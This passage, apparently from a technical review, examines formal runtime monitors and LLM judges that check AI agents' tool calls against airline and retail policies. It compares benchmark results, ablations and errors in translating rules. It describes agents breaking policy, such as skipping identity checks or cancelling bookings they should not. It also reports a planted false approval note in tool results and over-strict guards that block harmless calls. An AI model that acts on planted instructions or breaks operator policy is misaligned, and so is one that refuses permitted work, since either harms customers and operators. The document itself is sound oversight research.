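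For outcomes on the airline and retail tasks, the lower ratio is probably closer to the truth. A completed task leaves the database in the state the benchmark specifies, so if the benchmark's answer is right, the agent did not grant a forbidden refund or cancellation. Most violations in completed tasks must then be breaches of procedure. Some of these matter, such as changing an order before identifying the customer, but He and colleagues do not report how many.

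### How many violations a perfect score can hide

Suppose that agents without a monitor commit V violations of the written norms per 100 tasks, and that a share c of these fall under correctly encoded formal rules. The monitor stops cV violations. If blocking does not affect the others,

violations that remain = V(1 − c)

If the plans contain V = 30 violations and the formal rules cover a fraction c = 0.8 of them, the monitor stops 24 and 6 remain. The system's own score misses those 6 because no formal rule covers them, so the reported reduction is 100% when the true reduction is 80%.

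Blocking can raise or lower the number of remaining violations. A blocked agent may try another route and break a rule the monitor does not cover. If this happened after one block in ten, the 24 blocks would add 2.4 violations, for a total of 8.4. But a block that ends the task early prevents any violation the agent would have committed later.

Neither Kamath and colleagues nor He and colleagues estimated c for their systems. A comparison in He and colleagues' Soteria study gives a rough idea of how far a monitor's own score can be from an outside one. They translated their formulas into AgentSpec's rule format, used AgentSpec to block every call that broke the translated rules, and scored the runs with the original formulas. Across the four models, violations fell from 93 without a guardrail to 50 with AgentSpec on the airline tasks (a 46% reduction), and from 71 to 52 on the retail tasks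 (27%). AgentSpec would presumably have come close to 100% conformance if scored by the translated rules.

These figures may understate what AgentSpec could do with a better translation, and some of the original formulas may be hard to express in its format. But the gap arose between two versions of the same rules that the same team wrote. A written policy and its formal version could differ just as much, and a system's own score would not show the difference.

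Defenders of formal checking can reply that a monitor is meant to ensure conformance to reviewed rules. Every formal guarantee is relative to a specification, and He and colleagues claim only that their agents never violated the policy specifications. An airline whose staff have read and approved 24 rules benefits if no agent can break them. There were also no violations in 828 runs (207 tasks, each run once with each of four models), which is useful evidence that the software works as designed. Publishing the formulas lets outsiders find the gaps, including those described above.

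This is a good defence of the guarantee, but the 100% figure still does not measure how far violations of the airline's policy fell, and the comparison with the baselines is still unfair. An operator can rely on the guarantee to the extent that the rules are right, which someone has to establish separately.

### Final database states

The benchmarks' database comparison does not depend on the monitor's rules, and it supports the view that checking helps. By this measure, Reddy and colleagues' gates raised task completion, and Winston and colleagues' solver-based checker reduced invalid changes but did not eliminate them. Both results are far more modest than a fall to zero, but they are stronger evidence.

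The τ-bench score mostly reflects actions that change data. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that each additional wrong action of this type in τ-bench runs reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. The score is therefore well suited to detecting a forbidden cancellation, but it misses a skipped identity check that happened to do no harm.

The expected database can also be wrong. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks have known problems, including incorrect answers, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton also offers a cleaned set of the other 26. Some of the excluded tasks refer to dates in the past, which makes the requested action impossible. Agent-C and the Verifier Tax agents both attempted all 50 original tasks. If the expected answer breaks the policy,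 an agent gains a point for breaking the rule and loses it when a checker correctly blocks the action. These errors could therefore hide some of the benefit of checking and add noise to every completion rate.

### Labels from people and from other benchmarks

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, read 600 runs by five leading models to decide whether the agent broke a norm in each. Their benchmark originally labeled each test case by whether it was designed to lead to a violation. After reading what the agents did, they changed 32 of the labels, or 5.3%. An error rate of that size could easily hide a difference of a few points between two checkers.

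Their benchmark concentrates on violations that depend on facts the agent cannot see. For example, an agent might send a file to a colleague who is not allowed to read it, when nothing in the conversation or the tool results mentions the restriction. A monitor that examines only the record of tool calls would miss this violation, and so would a score based on that record. In the formula above, such violations belong to the share 1 − c. A checker needs access to the hidden facts to catch them, so Wu and Gong built one that consults a model of the organisation's data.

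Researchers can also test monitors on runs that someone else has recorded and labelled. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) does this for attacks on agents. One of its sources, AgentDojo, provides about 36,700 recorded runs, each labelled by the benchmark for whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished its task. Because the monitor's designers did not write the labels, researchers can use them to count both missed attacks and false alarms. They can also test every monitor on the same behaviour, which removes the random variation between runs. But a recording cannot show what an agent would have done after a block, so this method can measure how well a monitor detects violations but not how it affects safe success.

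### Checks validated against a second model of the policy

The compliance checks in *MANTRA* are meant to automate much of human review, which is slow. For each task, a language model (GPT-5.4) writes checks on the agent's tool calls, such as "this call must occur" or "this call must come after that one". It separately writes a world model of the same part of the policy, specifying what must be true before each tool call and what changes afterwards. The solver Z3 then searches runs of up to 16 calls for disagreements between the checks and the world model.

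Under one office-equipment policy, the agent should have someone fetch a monitor from the warehouse if one is in stock, and may order a new one only if none is. If the checks require the agent to look at the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but do not forbid a purchase order, Z3 can find a run in which the agent does both and also orders a new monitor. This run passes all the checks but violates the world model, which allows a purchase order only when the item is out of stock, so either the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict.

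If C stands for all the checks and P for the conditions that the world model places on the relevant calls, this search looks for a run that satisfies C ∧ ¬P and is otherwise consistent with the world model. A second search looks for checks that are too strict. For each check cⱼ, Z3 tries to satisfy

W ∧ (all checks except cⱼ) ∧ ¬cⱼ

where W is the whole world model. A solution is a run that the world model permits and that only cⱼ rejects. The demand for a flown-status check before every transfer to a human is the sort of rule that this search might flag. After each disagreement, a language model decides which side is wrong and proposes a repair. The first search can go through up to five rounds of this.

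Of the 703 tasks generated this way, 285 made it into the final benchmark. The researchers inspected every task that passed the automatic validation and removed about a dozen. They found no case where the language model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the world model. This is reassuring, because a shared mistake is the only error the comparison cannot detect, and it is a real possibility when one language model writes both from the same text. The method may also discard the ambiguous parts of a policy more often than the clear ones.

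The final set has 57 airline and 44 retail tasks based on the policies in τ²-bench, so researchers could use it to score systems such as Soteria and Agent-C with checks that the systems' developers did not write. The published tests cover only six models, all run without a monitor, and none came close to full compliance.

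## How much of the gain comes from the formal check

On scores that do not depend on the monitor's own rules, checked agents seem to do better than unchecked ones. But the check is usually not the only difference between them. A checked agent may also get a plan, extra attempts, error messages, more computation or a clearer statement of the rules, and any of these could improve compliance without a formal checker. Reddy and colleagues raise this problem about their own gates, which they did not compare with a more forceful prompt or a round of self-review. They also note that part of the recovery may come from the gate's explanation rather than the block. A better prompt could hardly replace the gate when a customer lies about a booking, because the agent then knows the rule but has the wrong facts, but whether it could do so when customers are honest is still unknown.

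### Soteria one component at a time

He and colleagues ran the airline tasks with four versions of Soteria, each adding one component to the previous one. The table also includes results from their main experiment for the agent without a guardrail. All figures are percentages.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: completion | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: completion | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
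|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 64 | 48 | 34 | 58 | 52 | 28 |
| Unverified plan | 74 | 54 | 44 | 54 | 58 | 32 |
| + plan verification | 80 | 56 | 46 | 56 | 56 | 32 |
| + sub-plans | 80 | 54 | 50 | 58 | 62 | 38 |
| + monitor | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 62 | 62 |

Plan verification alone did little. With GPT-5.4-mini, it raised conformance by three tasks out of 50 and safe success by one. With Gemini, it raised conformance by one task and didn't change safe success. It also raised the price per task by about half with GPT-5.4-mini and about a third with Gemini, presumably because the models had to rewrite rejected plans, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

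This is probably because the agent can depart from its plan. With sub-plans, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans fully passed verification, but the agent still broke a rule in a fifth of the tasks when it ran without the monitor.

The monitor was guaranteed to raise conformance to 100% with both models, so its effect on the other scores is more informative. With Gemini, safe success rose from 38% to 62% while completion stayed at 62%, so the agent broke far fewer rules without finishing fewer tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, completion rose too, by three tasks.

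Safe success was 26 points higher with the full system than with the unguarded agent when using GPT-5.4-mini, and 34 points higher when using Gemini. The two formal components, verification and the monitor, account for 12 of those points with GPT-5.4-mini and 24 with Gemini, and the plan and sub-plans account for the rest. Task completion rose by 12 points with GPT-5.4-mini, 8 of them from the formal components. With Gemini, the formal components lowered task completion by 2 points, while planning raised it by 12.

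These shares are rough. Each version attempted each task once, so most of the steps are small enough to be due to chance. The shares also depend on the order in which the components were added, because the test measures only what each component adds to the ones before it. He and colleagues never ran the monitor without verified plans, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the monitor, alone or with an unverified plan, could have produced most of the gain.

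### Five runs against a monitor without a plan

AgentSpec, which blocks forbidden calls but gives the agent no plan, comes closest to the missing version. He et al. ran AgentSpec five times on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, along with Soteria and two other baselines.

| System | Mean safe success (%) | 95% confidence interval | Mean conformance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | 50.8 | 46.3 to 55.3 | 100.0 |
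| AgentSpec | 48.0 | 45.5 to 50.5 | 91.2 |
| NeMo Guardrails (LLM judge) | 37.6 | 31.7 to 43.5 | 74.0 |
| No guardrail | 35.2 | 27.8 to 42.6 | 65.2 |

The intervals for Soteria and AgentSpec overlap. That alone does not rule out a real difference, but a standard calculation from the reported means and standard deviations puts Soteria's lead between about −2 and +7 points. AgentSpec gained about 13 points over the unguarded agent, compared with Soteria's 16. For this model, most of the improvement came with a simple formal monitor, and the verified plans added little detectable improvement.

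To save money and time, He and colleagues allowed Soteria three planning retries in these runs instead of eight. In its single run with eight retries, Soteria scored 60.0%, further above the five-run average than would usually happen by chance, so the extra computation from more retries probably helped. GPT-5.4-mini is also the model with which Soteria had its smallest lead on the airline tasks. With the other three models, it beat the best baseline by 26 to 40 points in single runs, far more than the variation between runs would explain.

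### VeriPlan's test with users

Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) also removed components from a system that checks whole plans, *VeriPlan*, but they measured users' opinions of it. VeriPlan uses GPT-4 to write the plan and translate the user's rules into temporal logic. The user confirms the translation and sets how strict each rule should be, and a model checker then tests the plan. The system reports any violations to both the user and the language model. In one example, a counsellor must escort three relatives, P2, P3 and P4, one at a time from a waiting room to a therapy room, and P3 must never be left alone with either of the others. A plan that takes P2 first fails because it leaves P3 alone with P4.

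Lee and colleagues compared versions of the system with different features removed and found that model checking improved the perceived quality of the plans and users' sense of control and transparency. This is useful evidence about whether people want such a system, but a plan can seem better without breaking fewer rules. A user who sees a list of passed checks may trust the plan more even if it has not changed. The study also had 12 participants, so it may have detected only large differences.

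### Whether the baselines had an equal chance

Soteria's baselines used the same language models, tools and policy text as Soteria. But the researchers scored them against 24 airline formulas, some of which require steps that a reader of the policy might consider unnecessary. The unguarded agent and the LLM judge received only the policy text. The comparison would have been fairer if their prompts had also listed the formulas' requirements in plain English.

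This might not have helped much. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turned each τ²-bench policy into a workflow graph that shows which step comes next, put the graph in a GPT-5.4 agent's prompt, and left the agent to follow the steps on its own. The share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 48% in airline and from 25% to 32.5% in telecom, but fell from 57.5% to 35% in retail. A short list of rules might be easier to follow than a graph, but clearer instructions evidently do not guarantee better compliance.

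The rule languages differed too. AgentSpec's rules can refer to earlier calls and their results, so they can express most requirements about the order of calls. He and colleagues say they translated their formulas for AgentSpec, but do not say how they wrote the rules for their other formal baseline, Agent Behavioral Contracts. Differences in the rules could therefore explain part of Soteria's lead over both baselines.

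The comparison was least equal in computation. Soteria could revise each plan up to eight times, while the baselines had only the ordinary conversation in which to recover. He and colleagues set reasoning effort to low for every system where the model allowed it, but Soteria's planning step still gave the model another chance to think. With GPT-5.4-mini, that step made each airline task four times as expensive. An unguarded agent with high reasoning effort and the same budget might have closed some of the gap. The unverified plan hints at how much, since it raised safe success by 10 points with GPT-5.4-mini and by 4 with Gemini, at several times the price.

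### Blocking with and without advice

A formal checker can flag a forbidden call, and it may also give the agent guidance on what to do next. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) compared systems with and without this guidance on four sets of tasks from MANTRA, a benchmark they had also built. MANTRA scores compliance with independently validated checks, so the score did not come from the formulas that the monitor enforces.

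MENTOR translates a written procedure into LTL formulas and constraints on call arguments. It uses the formulas to build a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses the results. It works out in advance which calls could make compliance impossible and which would bring the agent closer to meeting its remaining obligations. When it blocks a call, it suggests a specific permitted one. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is outstanding, until the number of calls reaches a limit.

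In one task, a user asks for a business-class seat on a short flight. The rules allow this only for urgent business, so the agent should book economy instead. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but it did not suggest economy, and in 5 of those runs the agent booked nothing. MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy class.

The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded over the four sets of tasks and four open-weight models.

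| System | Type of check | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | None | 46 |
| DynaGuard | LLM judge | 36 |
| Progent | Fixed rules that a language model can rewrite during the run | 46 |
| AgentSpec | Formal monitor | 51 |
| MENTOR | Formal monitor with advice | 65 |

Blocking alone thus gained about 5 points, and blocking with advice gained about 20. Anand and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules with the same automated procedure as MENTOR's, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The difference is not purely due to advice, because MENTOR's rule language can also express more, and that can matter a lot. Progent's rules examine only the arguments of the current call, so they cannot require one call to come before another, and Progent did no better than no checker.

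MENTOR also relies on a second language model to turn the user's request and free-text tool results into facts that the rules can use. On one set of tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in all three attempts at 80% of the tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the facts, but at no more than 7% when any of five untrained open-weight models did. On the retail tasks, the choice of second model made little difference. When rules depend on free text, the accuracy of the model that reads it limits how well a formal checker can work.

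The response to a violation also matters when the check stays the same. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, wrote rules about the order, number and arguments of tool calls in a first-order form of LTL. Their compliance score is the weighted share of these rules that a run satisfies, so it gives partial credit, unlike conformance. They tested seven models on artificial procedures with 2 to 50 required calls, using tools that perform simple arithmetic, and compared three settings:

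- **Baseline:** the agent runs freely, and a program scores the run afterwards.
- **Block-and-warn:** the checker blocks a forbidden call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged.
- **Soft-block:** the checker ends the run after the agent has broken the same rule three times.

Average compliance was 76% in the baseline, 85% with block-and-warn and 75% with soft-block. Soft-block, the stricter response, produced no gain, mostly because agents whose runs ended early could not recover from their mistakes. Even block-and-warn raised the share of correct answers by only about two percentage points. Because the tools were artificial, it is hard to say how large these effects would be in customer service.

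Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference solution. Average compliance on the full benchmark rose from 56% to 78% and correct answers from 13% to 57%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The model also improved on kinds of procedure it had not been trained on. Formal rules can therefore improve compliance without a checker that blocks anything. But the researchers did not train a model on the other two rewards alone, or on an LLM judge's score, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the formal score.

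### Formal checkers and LLM judges

In Soteria's five runs, AgentSpec's safe success was about 10 points higher than that of the LLM judge, NeMo Guardrails, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. This gap may not come only from the formal rules, because AgentSpec also had access to the agent's earlier calls. The judge, as He and colleagues describe it, was given only the proposed call, its arguments and the policy, so it had no way to determine whether the agent had already checked the flown status.

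*PolicyGuard* reports the opposite result from a test in which the LLM judge had more information. PolicyGuard's judge reads the whole conversation and a checklist for each tool before it allows a change to the database. ToolGuard, the formal checker in the comparison, uses programs generated by GPT-5.4 that can look up facts in the database but cannot read the conversation. The table shows the percentage of airline tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts.

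| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard (program) | PolicyGuard (LLM judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 | 32 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |

With the three larger models, ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes and PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%. Many of ToolGuard's blocks must have stopped permitted changes, because success on tasks that require a change fell sharply with two of those models. The judge depended heavily on the information it received. In a version without the checklist, removing the conversation from the judge's input cut success on the same tasks from 26% to zero in 104 runs.

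PolicyGuard's judge also outperformed simple self-review. When GPT-5.4 had to reconsider each change with the same policy and checklist but no separate judge, its score rose by 4 points instead of 12. A second look seems to explain some of the gain, but not most of it. *PolicyGuide* has a language-model judge track the agent's place in the workflow graph and name the next step. This raised the four-attempt score from 46% to 62% on the airline tasks and from 25% to 67.5% on 40 telephone tasks. When the judge gave advice from the plain policy instead of the graph, the scores were 52% and 35%. Structured rules and outside guidance can evidently produce large gains together, even when a language model makes every judgement and there is no formal check of compliance.

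The MENTOR experiments are less favourable to judges. DynaGuard could see the calls that had already run, yet it did worse than both AgentSpec and no checker. In one airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly treated them all as needing the user's confirmation. DynaGuard is a specialised guard model, whereas PolicyGuard used the same leading models as the agents, so the quality of the judge probably explains much of the difference.

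*OpenComputer* (2026) comes closer to comparing the two methods on equal terms, although it measures task completion rather than compliance. A program and an LLM judge used the same checklist to assess 120 finished computer tasks. The program matched human verdicts on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The comparison was still unequal because the program could read the exact state of each application, while the judge had to infer it from partial evidence.

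Agreement between a formal rule and a judge can also be misleading. Elkoussy and Perez tested whether every name and number in an agent's answer had appeared in a tool result, and compared the results with those of an LLM judge that read the same run. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, but chance alone would have produced about 75%. The rule was too generous with refusals, since it passed any that contained nothing to verify.

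Arguments cannot change how a formal checker applies a rule, an advantage that average scores don't show. In one PolicyGuard test, the researchers planted a false note of approval in the tool results. Changes still reached the database in 2 of 96 runs with the judge and 11 of 96 without it. A correct formal rule that reads the booking itself would have stopped every forbidden cancellation, regardless of the note.

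### Whether stronger models gain less

Better models usually break fewer rules, so a checker has less to correct. The MENTOR results show this most clearly. The table gives average success, in percent, over the four sets of tasks.

| Agent | Without MENTOR | With MENTOR | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 55 | 27 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46 | 66 | 20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47 | 72 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57 | 69 | 12 |
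| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61 | 67 | 6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 62 | 68 | 6 |

In other studies, too, the gain depended on the model. Agent-C's gains were much smaller for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for the Qwen models. In the AgentLTL study, block-and-warn slightly reduced the compliance of the two models that had complied best without it. PolicyGuard, which is not a formal checker, added 16 points with GPT-5.4-mini but only 6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

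A stronger model that commits fewer violations can still gain nearly as much from formal checking, because it may recover better after a block. Reddy and colleagues' gates blocked at least one call in 33% of GPT-4o-mini's attempts and 17% of GPT-5.2's, but the overall gains were similar, at 12.4 and 10.4 points. On tasks where a gate intervened, success rose by 19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 33 with GPT-5.2. The overall gain for GPT-5.2 is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

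Soteria's results do not fit a simple trend either. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 82% of airline tasks, compared with 58% to 64% for the three smaller models. On the retail tasks, all four complied about equally often, yet Opus gained the most in safe success, probably because of the plan. Planning could still improve safe success in models that hardly ever break a rule.

The strongest agents in these comparisons, such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, were leading models of early 2026. The studies do not show how often the leading models of late 2026 break the same rules, but checking probably improves the newer models' average scores by less. Even a small gain could matter at scale. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of conversations, a perfect monitor can raise conformance by only one percentage point, but it would prevent violations in 10,000 of every million conversations.

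### A comparison that would isolate the check

The most direct test would give the same agent either a formal checker or an LLM judge and keep everything else the same:

- **Rules:** both checkers enforce the same reviewed list, as formulas for one and in plain English for the other.
- **Facts:** both can see the conversation, the earlier calls and the same database records.
- **Retries and computation:** the agent gets the same number of attempts after a block and the same total budget for tokens.
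- **Messages:** the agent receives the same wording when either checker blocks a call for the same reason.
- **Scoring:** the final database and compliance checks written by other people decide the result.

The difference in safe success between the first two groups would measure what formal logic adds to a competent judge. A third group, in which the agent reviews its own calls with the same budget, would measure the effect of a second look alone. Running all three groups with and without an unverified plan would separate the effect of the check from the effect of planning, which Soteria's cumulative test could not do. Half of the blocked agents could receive a bare refusal instead of an explanation, to measure how much the explanation helps.

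*FormalJudge* (2026) uses part of this design. It compares a formal method for detecting deception in records of agents' runs with six ways of prompting an LLM judge, all given the same context. But judging finished runs cannot show how an agent responds to being blocked.

The experiment would need more runs than most of these studies had. In Soteria's five runs, safe success typically varied by about 4 points from one run to the next. With that much variation, each group would need about ten runs through the 50 airline tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

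## Whether the gain survives when a language model writes the rules

People wrote or corrected the formal rules behind most of the gains described so far. For Soteria, He and colleagues spent a few hours revising formulas that a language model had drafted, and Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates themselves. This work requires someone who understands both the policy and the logic, and they have to repeat part of it whenever the policy changes. A language model could do it more cheaply, but a checker enforces a faulty rule as strictly as a correct one, in every conversation where the rule applies.

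Comparisons on the same tasks suggest that most of the benefit remains when a language model writes the rules. But these rules usually miss more violations than hand-written ones, and they may also block more permitted actions.

### Machine-written and hand-written rules on the same tasks

Generated rules matched hand-written ones most closely in the Agent-C study. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules from the retail policy, then tested them with Qwen3-8B on the ordinary retail tasks. Conformance was 100% and safe success was 42.11%, both the same as with the hand-written rules. But only one model wrote rules, for one agent and one set of tasks. The researchers also do not specify which rules they used to score conformance. If they used the generated ones, the score had to be 100%. Safe success is more informative because it also depends on the benchmark's database check.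 The equal safe success rates suggest that the generated rules did not block many more useful calls than the hand-written ones.

Claude also had a lot of help from its prompt, which included a complete rule for cancelling an order, an explanation of the rule language and a list of 11 ready-made functions for querying the database. People had therefore already decided which facts the rules could use. One function, for example, tests whether a payment method matches the one used for the original order, and that test makes up most of the refund rule.

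The paper prints both versions of one rule, which governs the tool that opens a customer's profile. In the hand-written version, the agent must first look up the customer by email, or by name and zip code, and the lookup must return the owner of that profile. Claude's version, as printed, requires a successful email lookup but does not require the result to match the profile. An agent that had correctly identified one customer could therefore open another customer's profile without breaking this rule.

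Claude also added six conditions, one for each tool that changes an order, requiring the agent to open a profile before using that tool. Kamath and colleagues consider these conditions redundant because other rules cover them. The conditions also have almost no effect, because Claude joined them with "or" and each one holds automatically if the agent never uses its tool. The group can fail only if an agent uses all six tools without opening a profile first.

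Ordinary retail tasks are unlikely to expose either flaw, because customers mostly ask about their own orders. The adversarial tasks, in which some customers try to change other people's orders, would have been a better test, but Kamath and colleagues report no results on those tasks for the generated rules.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write AgentSpec rules for three kinds of agent. The prompt described the agent and its tools and included three example rules. For the code and household agents, it also included a tenth of the dataset's risky cases, and the researchers tested the rules on the rest.

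| Agent | Rules written by o1 | Risky cases in the test | Share blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25 | 675 | 87.26 |
| Household | 10 | 225 | 95.56 |
| Driving | 6 | 8 | 62.50 |

The hand-written AgentSpec rules blocked over 90% of the unsafe code and all the hazards in the other two settings. Some of the rules that o1 wrote were too closely tied to the examples in the prompt. A rule against deleting important configuration files protected only the files and folders named in those examples. Other rules lacked a necessary condition. One meant to prevent the agent from misplacing a lighted candle did not check whether the agent was picking one up. In the driving tests, o1 applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane.

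### "Precision" and "recall" in the AgentSpec study

For the household agent, Wang and colleagues report that o1's rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. If these terms have their usual meanings, about 96% of the cases the rules blocked were really risky, and the rules missed 29% of all risky cases.

But the researchers also describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules blocked, 215 out of 225, which is recall by the usual definition. The other figure, 70.96%, is probably precision. It equals 215 out of 303, which would mean 215 correct blocks and 88 blocks of safe tasks. No whole number of cases out of 225 gives that percentage. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to missed hazards, but false alarms probably explain it.

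If this is right, o1's rules missed only 4% of the hazards, but 29% of their blocks were mistakes. If the test had one safe task for each risky one, the rules blocked about 39% of the safe tasks. One rule could easily have caused many of these errors. For example, o1 turned the vague instruction "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a complete ban on pouring, so the agent could not water a houseplant.

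### Uncorrected rules for detecting incidents

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system in which the agent checks after each step whether it has caused an incident, such as exposing a sensitive file, and tries to repair the damage. The checks are in plain English and the agent judges whether they apply, so they are not formal rules. The study is still useful here because it compares rules written by developers with rules that GPT-5 wrote and nobody corrected. The table shows the percentage of incidents detected. The developers' figures are totals over the risk categories in the paper.

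| Agent | Developers' rules | GPT-5's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 95.6 | 84.6 |
| Household | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Computer use | 93.6 | 88.6 |

The difference for computer-use agents is small in absolute terms: 3 of 47 incidents were missed under the developers' rules and 5 of 44 under GPT-5's. The difference for code agents is much more reliable because each test included more than 550 incidents.

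GPT-5's rules had some of the same faults as o1's. A check for a metal fork in a microwave could miss other dangerous objects, while the check "microwave may cause a fire hazard" was so general that it could raise false alarms. GPT-5 also proposed impossible repairs, such as restoring a file that the agent had permanently deleted. The developers' rules raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. Xiao and colleagues do not report this test for GPT-5's rules, which may therefore raise more false alarms, a disadvantage that detection rates don't measure.

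The MENTOR experiments provide better evidence about the overall gain, because an automated procedure wrote the rules and separate benchmark checks scored the runs. Average success on those checks rose from 46% to 65%, which shows that machine-written rules can produce a large gain. The experiments did not test hand-written rules, so it is unclear how much larger the gain could have been with them.

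### Four ways to translate an airline policy

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of translating the 1,242-word τ²-bench airline policy into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for SMT solvers.

1. **Direct prompting.** A language model wrote the SMT-LIB code in one go, using an existing framework called Proof of Thought. The code often contained syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules. This design consistently failed on realistic policies.
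2. **A repair loop.** The researchers returned Z3's error messages to the model so that it could fix the code. This produced 50 to 60 lines of valid SMT-LIB, but the code left out many essential constraints. The model did better when it wrote Python code for Z3 instead.
3. **A commercial tool.** The Automated Reasoning tool in Amazon's Bedrock service produced around 600 lines. An LLM judge estimated that these covered about 95% of the policy. Many of the rules were still under-constrained.
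4. **The commercial tool with manual tuning.** The researchers gave the tool extra instructions to make the constraints tight, then reviewed and corrected its output. They defined missing variables, converted timestamps and simplified some declarations. They also ran the benchmark to find rules that permitted too much and repaired them.

Each design left errors that were harder to notice than the previous design's. A syntax error stops the solver, so it is obvious at once. A reviewer can find a missing clause by comparing the rules with the policy. An under-constrained rule looks like a translation of the right clause, and the LLM judge may well have counted such clauses as covered. People notice the fault only when they work through the logic or see a forbidden call go through.

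The Bedrock tool makes the first of these checks easier. According to *VERAFI* (2025), which describes a system for financial agents, the method behind the tool states each rule both formally and in ordinary language. This helps a reviewer who cannot read SMT-LIB, but only if the two versions mean the same thing. A sentence about cancelling within 24 hours could look correct even if the formula beside it is too weak.

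Winston and colleagues tested the agent only with the fourth design, so their results do not show how many violations the manual tuning prevented. Because they used benchmark runs to find faults, the results also do not show how well the rules would work on new requests.

### The 24-hour rule written both ways

Formulas show exactly where the under-constrained cancellation rule goes wrong. Let h be the number of hours since booking, and let A mean that the policy allows the cancellation. Leaving out the policy's exceptions for the moment, the commercial tool's version amounts to:

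h ≤ 24 ⇒ A

If the booking is at most 24 hours old, the agent may cancel it. People usually understand such a sentence to mean that the agent may not cancel later, but the formula imposes no restriction on older bookings. A version that includes the prohibition is:

A ⇔ h ≤ 24

Here, the agent may cancel if the booking is at most 24 hours old, and only then.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel after 30 hours. The checker adds h = 30 and A to the rule, and Z3 determines whether all three can be true together.

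| Rule | Constraints at 30 hours | Z3's answer | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| h ≤ 24 ⇒ A | (30 ≤ 24 ⇒ A) ∧ A | SAT | Runs |
| A ⇔ h ≤ 24 | (A ⇔ 30 ≤ 24) ∧ A | UNSAT | Blocked |

In the first row, "30 ≤ 24" is false. An implication with a false condition is always true, so A can be true. In the second row, A must be false because 30 is greater than 24, and this contradicts the added assumption that A is true.

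Z3 returns SAT with either rule for a booking made 10 hours ago, so testing only permitted cancellations would not reveal the error. A test suite also needs requests that the policy forbids, preferably some just outside each limit.

The stricter formula can cause the opposite problem. The airline lets business-class passengers cancel at any time, and insured passengers cancel for certain reasons. A closer translation is:

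A ⇔ (h ≤ 24 ∨ business class ∨ insured with a covered reason)

If the language model leaves out "business class", the checker will block cancellations that the policy allows. To write a precise rule, the model has to find every exception, including any in a different part of the policy.

The stricter test described earlier, which allows a call only if permission follows from the rules and the known facts, would also fix the 30-hour case. With the original formula, permission follows at 10 hours but not at 30, so the checker would block the late cancellation. A permission missing from the rules would then cause an unnecessary refusal rather than a violation. An operator may prefer that if a language model wrote the rules, nobody reviewed them, and a wrong cancellation does more harm than a transfer to a human.

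### Which errors cause violations and which cost tasks

Translation errors fall into four groups with different effects.

| Error | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | A formula refers to a variable that nobody defined | The solver reports an error and cannot check the rule |
| Omitted clause | No rule requires the customer's confirmation | Missed violations, or lost tasks if the clause was an exception |
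| Under-constrained rule | The rule permits early cancellations but does not forbid late ones | Missed violations |
| Over-strict rule | A safety rule bans all pouring | Lost tasks |

If a rule has invalid syntax, a system that skips it lets violations through, and a system that refuses every action it cannot check leaves tasks unfinished. But the error is at least easy to detect before anyone uses the system.

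Missing or overly loose rules are more dangerous than overly strict ones because they leave more violations uncovered, and a system's own conformance score cannot show this. Overly strict rules are easier to notice because agents finish fewer tasks and customers complain. A developer who keeps adjusting the rules until complaints stop could therefore make them looser than the policy.

Errors also add up over a whole policy. Soteria has 24 formulas for the airline tasks. If a language model wrote each one correctly with a probability of 95%, and its errors were independent, the chance that all 24 were correct would be

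0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

On average, 1.2 of the rules would be wrong. Even with 99% accuracy per rule, the chance of a fully correct set would be only 79%. Some errors matter more than others, but high accuracy on individual translations does not make a long policy safe to use without review.

### Translation accuracy from GPT-4o to GPT-5

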